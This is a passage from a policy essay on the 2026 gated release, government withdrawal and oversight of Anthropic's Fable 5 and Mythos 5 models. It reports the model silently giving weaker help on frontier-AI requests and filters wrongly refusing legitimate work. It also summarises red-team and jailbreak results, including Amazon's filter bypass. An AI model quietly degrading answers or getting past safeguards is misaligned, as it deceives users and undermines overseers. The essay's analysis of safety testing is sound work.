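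Professional testers made more progress than the contestants. The UK AI Security Institute took a few hours to get Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute called these results interim and was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. Trajectory Labs, a private firm, got the Opus variant to exploit a flaw in Firefox. Adapting the firm's method to the final safeguards took five days.

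Together, the tests are good evidence that a casual attacker would fail and an expert would need days, but they do not show that a well-funded group working for months would fail. Anthropic thought that a determined and sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching the unfiltered biology abilities, for example by stealing the weights. A withheld ability is therefore less safe than an X-15 that has landed with empty tanks.

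### Who judged it ready

In April, Anthropic made general release conditional on progress on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. In June, it said the safeguards must be strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse". Neither version included a pass mark, such as the number of days the safeguards must withstand expert attackers.

Anthropic wrote that it expected the filters to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, which was the closest thing to a standard for judging them. The results were fairly good by that standard, but Anthropic published it on the day of the release, together with the decision to release.

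On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the highly robust safeguards a general release would need. CyberScoop reported at the time that the company would not release models of this class to the public for that reason. A week later, Anthropic said the safeguards were robust enough and released one of these models.

The work must have been well advanced on 2 June, and the last tests may have shown that the safeguards met the condition. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public contest had also collected most or all of its 100,000 attempts by 5 June. Without a pass mark, though, people outside the company can't tell whether the safeguards met the original condition or an easier one.

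Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold anything back in April, according to a footnote in the Mythos Preview system card. A separate compliance framework has two tiers of cyber risk, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower one, for models that still need human help with large operations. It chose to add the extra blocks anyway. The company deserves credit for being more careful than its rules required, but because the precaution was voluntary, it could have dropped it just as freely.

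Anthropic also made the decision itself. Outside testers supplied evidence, and the company consulted the US government about who should get Mythos 5. In the published account of Fable's release, no outside tester could block the release the way the B-52 pilot could block a launch with the arming switch.

Anthropic admits that it made the filters broad instead of precise so that it could launch sooner, and accepted that they would wrongly block more requests. This is better than missing more attacks, because users notice wrongly blocked requests and complain, while a missed attack may go unnoticed until it does damage.

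### The bypass that Amazon found

Within three days of the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's filter. It responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both models until the end of June.

The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If those results are right, the bypass was real but gave attackers no new abilities.

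This case shows that the phrase "no universal jailbreak" is ambiguous. Anthropic had set Fable's filter to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so a jailbreak can get through the filter and still reach only something harmless. Anthropic says Amazon's method was a jailbreak of this kind. A government official who reads that someone broke the safeguards may not see the difference between this and a harmful jailbreak, and in June there was no agreed scale for explaining it.

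Anthropic later worked with its partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The combined rating runs from 0 to 4. In one example, a jailbroken model reveals Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. It would have rated higher in December 2021, when, in the example, no other tool could find it.

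Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, though it interrupted more harmless programming work. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That model's filter made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch but still interrupted people more than Opus 5's.

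### Legitimate work refused

Anthropic's early data showed that the fallback occurred in under 5% of Fable sessions. That average doesn't show how heavily the filter affected particular users. A biologist may have triggered it with most of her questions, even if someone drafting contracts never did. Dianne Penn of Anthropic acknowledged that the cautious filtering would catch some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

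Zvi Mowshowitz was annoyed that he couldn't ask Fable about its own system card, but in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* he answers people who complained that they were not getting the full model. He argues that without the filter, Anthropic would not have given them Mythos, and they would have had Opus for everything instead of for one session in twenty. His reply is convincing for most users, but less so for a biologist, who gained very little from the release if nearly all of her questions go to Opus anyway.

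The filter also reduces privacy. Anthropic requires that all traffic on these models, including from business customers, be kept for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train on the data and to log each time a person looks at it. A hospital or law firm may still find this hard to accept, and Anthropic has since made exceptions for some customers.

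At first, when Fable detected certain requests about building frontier AI, it gave less effective help without telling the user. Mowshowitz's post on thezvi calls this a serious mistake, and Anthropic reversed it within 48 hours after an angry reaction. These requests now go visibly to Opus as well. A legitimate user who sees a block can complain or apply for access, but a researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may believe it.

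### What vetting can establish

For the first six months, Anthropic mostly chose who got the unblocked cyber abilities. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply under published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organizations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
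| Red Team | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier. Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are still forbidden in every tier. Biology has a separate program, and approval for one program does not give access to the other. This arrangement is closer to the proposed template than a single release would be, because users get only the dangerous abilities that their work requires.

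Individuals who apply for the Defense tier show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. This confirms that they are the person in the document but can't show how they will use the model, and a criminal with no record could pass. The check still makes it harder for banned users to return and gives investigators a name.

The Red Team tier requires evidence of professional work. A small testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. A fraudster would have trouble assembling all this in a week, but so might an honest newcomer. Evidence of past work also doesn't rule out dangerous requests in the future.

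An attacker could also take over a vetted user's account. Anthropic therefore requires Red Team applicants to have phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks. It stores the traffic of most users in the program and can withdraw access at any time. These measures matter more than the initial vetting once an approved employee decides to misuse the model or has a password stolen.

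The model can't do this vetting itself because it can't verify a user's claim to have permission from a system's owner. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

### OpenAI's parallel program

OpenAI took a similar route a week after Glasswing began. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April through its Trusted Access for Cyber program and limited it to vetted users. By June, according to Axios, OpenAI was vetting both individual researchers and organizations. Anthropic had started with organizations it picked for the reach of their software, so independent researchers had a more obvious way into OpenAI's program that spring. Anthropic's October rules narrowed this difference by opening the Defense tier of Mythos to individuals.

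Anthropic's November comparison lists OpenAI's later cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, at 61% on a test where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Anthropic notes that each company's score came from different tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide. Two companies now had reserved models of broadly similar strength, which matters more for release policy than the gap. If either company vetted users carelessly, an attacker could get access there, however careful the other was.

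### Choosing who can defend themselves

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers" and reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The objection to selective access is that if a model can find flaws in anyone's software, companies that get it early can repair their own before attackers arrive, while the rest stay exposed to flaws they may not know about.

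Anthropic chose its partners by how many people an attack on their code could affect. This is a sensible way to protect the most people when places are limited, but it favors large organizations. Some of the first partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also sell security products, so early access might help them against smaller competitors. Anthropic, a private company, made these choices without having to justify each refusal in public.

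Some of the benefits spread beyond the partners. When the maintainers of an operating system fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who could never have got access to the model themselves. This makes the Linux Foundation and the maintainers of open-source software good choices as partners. But such fixes don't help a town's water company whose weakness is in its own badly configured network, which nobody else will repair.

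Access has also widened quickly. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an August expansion through security partners and $35 million in credits for people who fix open-source software. From September, any company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use Claude Security, a scanning product that runs on Mythos 5.1. Customers get many of the model's discoveries but can't direct it freely, which seems better than a choice between full access and none.

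But early access was most valuable while few others had it. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, and open-weight models have recently been about half a year behind on cybersecurity. An organization admitted to the program in October had lost much of its head start. Anthropic also says the slow part is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them, and three security organizations warned in a joint report cited by CyberScoop that attackers using AI could overwhelm defenders. A small organization may therefore need engineers to do this work more than a place in the program.

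The strongest defense of selective access is that the alternatives were worse. Releasing Mythos to everyone in April would have given it to attackers while thousands of flaws were still unpatched, and withholding it from everyone would have left those flaws for the next company's model to find. Some selection was justified, but that doesn't settle who should do the selecting. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might be the best place for this work in the medium term.

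Its October program keeps decisions inside the company, except that it reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government. A foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid at that level therefore depends on both. A refused applicant may reapply after seven days, but the published rules mention no outside appeal. Having two suppliers helps a little, because an applicant Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI. An outside appeal would help more, and neither company would have to give an applicant access before the appeal succeeded.

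## The United States government and the release of AI models, June 2026 onward

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government made the company withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version Anthropic kept for vetted users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Before the withdrawal, AI companies had mostly decided for themselves when to release a model. The withdrawal showed that the government could overrule them, and that a company could recall a model the public was already using.

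### A voluntary review

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for developers. The test has a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

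Under the order, those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the last month before release. The government would therefore see a model before a group like Anthropic's Glasswing partners did, and the public would get it last.

The order doesn't specify what happens if officials dislike what they find. It sets no standard a model must meet, and it disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, the government's position was like that of the X-15's launch panel operator, who could watch the aircraft and warn the pilots but had no switch. The order's test covers only hacking, although Anthropic had found biology at least as worrying in Fable 5.

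The order's wording came out of a dispute over whether the review would stay voluntary. According to Lawfare, a draft that circulated 12 days before the signing gave the government 90 days of access, and critics feared it would turn into licensing. After the signing, OpenAI said it would comply, and Anthropic called the order an important step.

### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, and the letter relied on export controls. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement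 covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, although the Commerce Department hadn't told it to cut off Americans. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, who could still use its older models. Partners who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software also lost access, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that this weakened the cyber defenses of allied countries too.

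Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The explanation that the government had learned of the bypass found by Amazon's researchers comes mostly from Anthropic, the company being punished. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor flaws that were already known.

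Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release one, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. This is a strong argument if the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, as Anthropic's later tests indicated. But officials had to judge an alarming report about a three-day-old model. X-15 crews also turned back because of reports that proved mistaken, and they were right to do so.

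Unlike the X-15 crews, who knew beforehand which faults would make them turn back and usually lost a day to a false alarm, Anthropic did not know what standard it had failed, and it lost 19 days. It may also have thought it already had permission. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. In July, Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the restrictions had not gone through review by other agencies and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

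It is also doubtful that the law Commerce used covers this situation. Someone who uses a hosted model receives its answers, while the weights stay on the company's computers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter targeted the models themselves, not particular answers. The answers a user might one day get don't exist yet, and Commerce's own export office has said that potential access does not count as a release. An expert quoted by the Miami Herald said this was the first time the department had used this power, which comes from a 2018 law. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what the new use of export controls would mean for other AI companies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions less than two weeks later, so the legal question remains open.

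### What changed before the models came back

Access to the models returned in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day. At that point Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Mythos partners, including those abroad.

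The main technical change was the new classifier that blocked Amazon's method. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both the old and new ones were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to be offline for nearly three weeks.

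Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most advanced future models and their safeguards, and to assign its own staff to help with the tests. It said it would tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share the fixes so that officials could test them, and set aside computing power for government research. Much of this would help an outside tester who has a model for less than a week. But Anthropic made these promises while its best products were off the market, so they are weak evidence of what a company would volunteer.

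### How well the recall worked

A mistaken release of a hosted model need not be permanent, which is an advantage over the flight cases. Anthropic was removing Fable 5 from use on the day it received the letter, three days after launch, whereas an X-15 could not be reattached to its carrier aircraft after the drop.

But a recall only prevents further use. If someone had used Fable 5 to write an attack program on 10 June, they would still have had the program on 13 June. The recall also stopped far more than the activity that worried the government. Lawyers drafting contracts lost access to Fable 5, as did people probing for software flaws and the defenders the withdrawal was presumably meant to protect. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to the weaker Opus 4.8 while it repaired the filter, and kept Fable 5 available for everything else, but this would not have satisfied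 the license requirement, which applied to the whole model.

A company can recall only the models it hosts. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on open models if the government applies them at the right points. But the finished framework excludes open models, according to people who described it to Axios in August (*Scoop*, 2026). It also includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

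The government would therefore review closed models, which a company can withdraw after release, but not open models, which nobody can withdraw. There is a case for this, because the strongest American models are closed and reviewers' time is limited. Chinese companies, which make many of the best open models, would probably not join a voluntary American program anyway. But irreversible releases most need review beforehand, and the program would not cover an American company that published a dangerous open model.

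### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June, but the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

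OpenAI agreed but said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and network defenders. CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July.

For OpenAI's customers, this was a much better way to stop a release than the one used on Anthropic. Nobody had built a business on GPT-5.6 yet, so customers didn't lose a tool they depended on. The delay lasted 13 days, and the partners could use the model in the meantime. The delay was like an abort on the way to the drop point, while Fable 5 was withdrawn after the drop.

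Officials also described the government's role differently in the two cases. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to GovConWire. About a week later, in July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

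### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, disagrees with the official and calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article (Conner, 2026). He makes the argument more fully in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to licensing, he writes, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After Commerce forced Anthropic's models off the market, every other developer knew what might happen if it refused a request.

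Some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release, describes the order as creating an involuntary preapproval regime. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order, before either model ran into trouble.

The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, presents it as a formal version of existing programs such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave cybersecurity defenders a model before the public got it. Supporters can also point out that companies may decline to take part. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully create a compulsory permit system under this order, because the order invokes no statute that would authorize one, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

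The last point is correct about the order but doesn't help much in practice, because Commerce used a different law and Anthropic complied without waiting for a court. OpenAI said it accepted the limited launch as "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests the company thought its general release depended on keeping officials satisfied.

For about a month in the summer of 2026, the government in effect had a veto over the two companies' best models. It is less clear how much of that veto remains. Both models were out within weeks, there seems to have been no second forced withdrawal, and companies have kept releasing stronger models. But the threat of export controls remains, and there would be no public record if a company delayed a launch because of a private phone call.

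"Licensing" may even be too generous a word. A company applying for an ordinary license can usually read the conditions and, if refused, find out why and appeal, but Anthropic could do none of this on 12 June.

### What the government has kept secret

The administration finished the framework around 1 August and showed it to selected companies, but has not published it. According to the people who spoke to Axios, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they will release. Testing a near-final version is sensible for the same reason that it was better to test an X-15 under the wing than to test a replica. However, a company may have been using the model internally for weeks or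 months before the government sees it.

One reported rule would limit employees' access to the model during the 30 days and require detailed logs of who used it. Axios doesn't specify whether these are the company's employees or the government's. If they are the company's, the government would be asking developers to stop most internal work on a model for a month. If they are the government's, the rule would only guard against leaks.

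The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part, according to Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. More than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. On 30 October the government refused to hand over any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

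The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A draft of the executive order from May is the only record the government offered on its legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

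The dates of those messages are the best public evidence that officials kept clearing partners for at least two months after GPT-5.6 went on sale. They do not show whether the government turned anyone down, or what happens to a company that ignores its advice.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it and might show attackers what to look for. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. But neither reason explains why the public can't know who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can challenge it. The order classified the test and its threshold but, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out, not the framework.

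The secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party a new model before an election and denies it to the other. He has no evidence that this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so outsiders had some reason to wonder whether the restrictions were only about safety. Published rules would have made that question easier to settle.

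### What the states require

State laws on frontier AI are public and apply to every large developer, but none of the three main ones gives an official the power to decide whether a model may be released. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of their risk assessments. If a critical safety incident occurs after release, they have 15 days to report it to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

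California's law also covers internal use. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use. These requirements are more relevant to the Hugging Face break-in than anything in the federal order, but the law gives the state no power to stop the internal use.

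SB 53 does not require a model to reach any particular level of safety. Developers choose their own thresholds, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking the rules in their own published frameworks. This makes a promise like "we will not release until the safeguards work" enforceable, but a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. It may also change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. For a company with billions in revenue, the fine is small compared with what a few weeks' delay might cost.

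New York's legislature came closer to setting a real condition on release in 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops that ban and follows California's approach. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

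Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is a requirement that large developers undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a test it promised to run. But because audits are annual and new models come out every few months, the auditor will often find this only after the model has been released.

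### Asking permission first

Several critics of the government's actions in June still want it to have the power to stop a release. On the day it lost Fable 5, Anthropic said the government should have this power, provided the process was set in law, transparent and based on technical facts. Conner suggests Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule him. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order contains most of the structure for a workable system and should have made it compulsory.

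Under a power to block, a release goes ahead unless an official intervenes in time. A stronger proposal is approval regulation, in which a developer may not release a covered model until a regulator agrees, much as a drug company must wait for approval to sell a new drug. Silence from the regulator then means no, as an unlit lamp did on the X-15. If the regulator is short of staff or slow to understand a new danger, an approval rule would still hold the model back, whereas a power to block may have no effect.

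Under an approval rule, a slow regulator would also delay the release of safe models. Open models are about half a year behind on cybersecurity, so a four-month review would use up most of the head start that a restricted release could give defenders. The regulator would need a standard to apply, and there is still no agreed measure of how well safeguards must resist attack. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle, but warns that a process based on White House discretion could become permanent before anyone outside has had a say.

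Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law first, since American courts are reluctant to find a power this large in an old statute. Developers could also argue that having to get permission before publishing violates the First Amendment.

A permit works only if the regulator is willing to enforce its conditions, and the FAA waived the condition on pilot error for SpaceShipTwo. An AI regulator would face pressure to grant similar waivers if a product were popular and the company were impatient to release it, probably with more money at stake.
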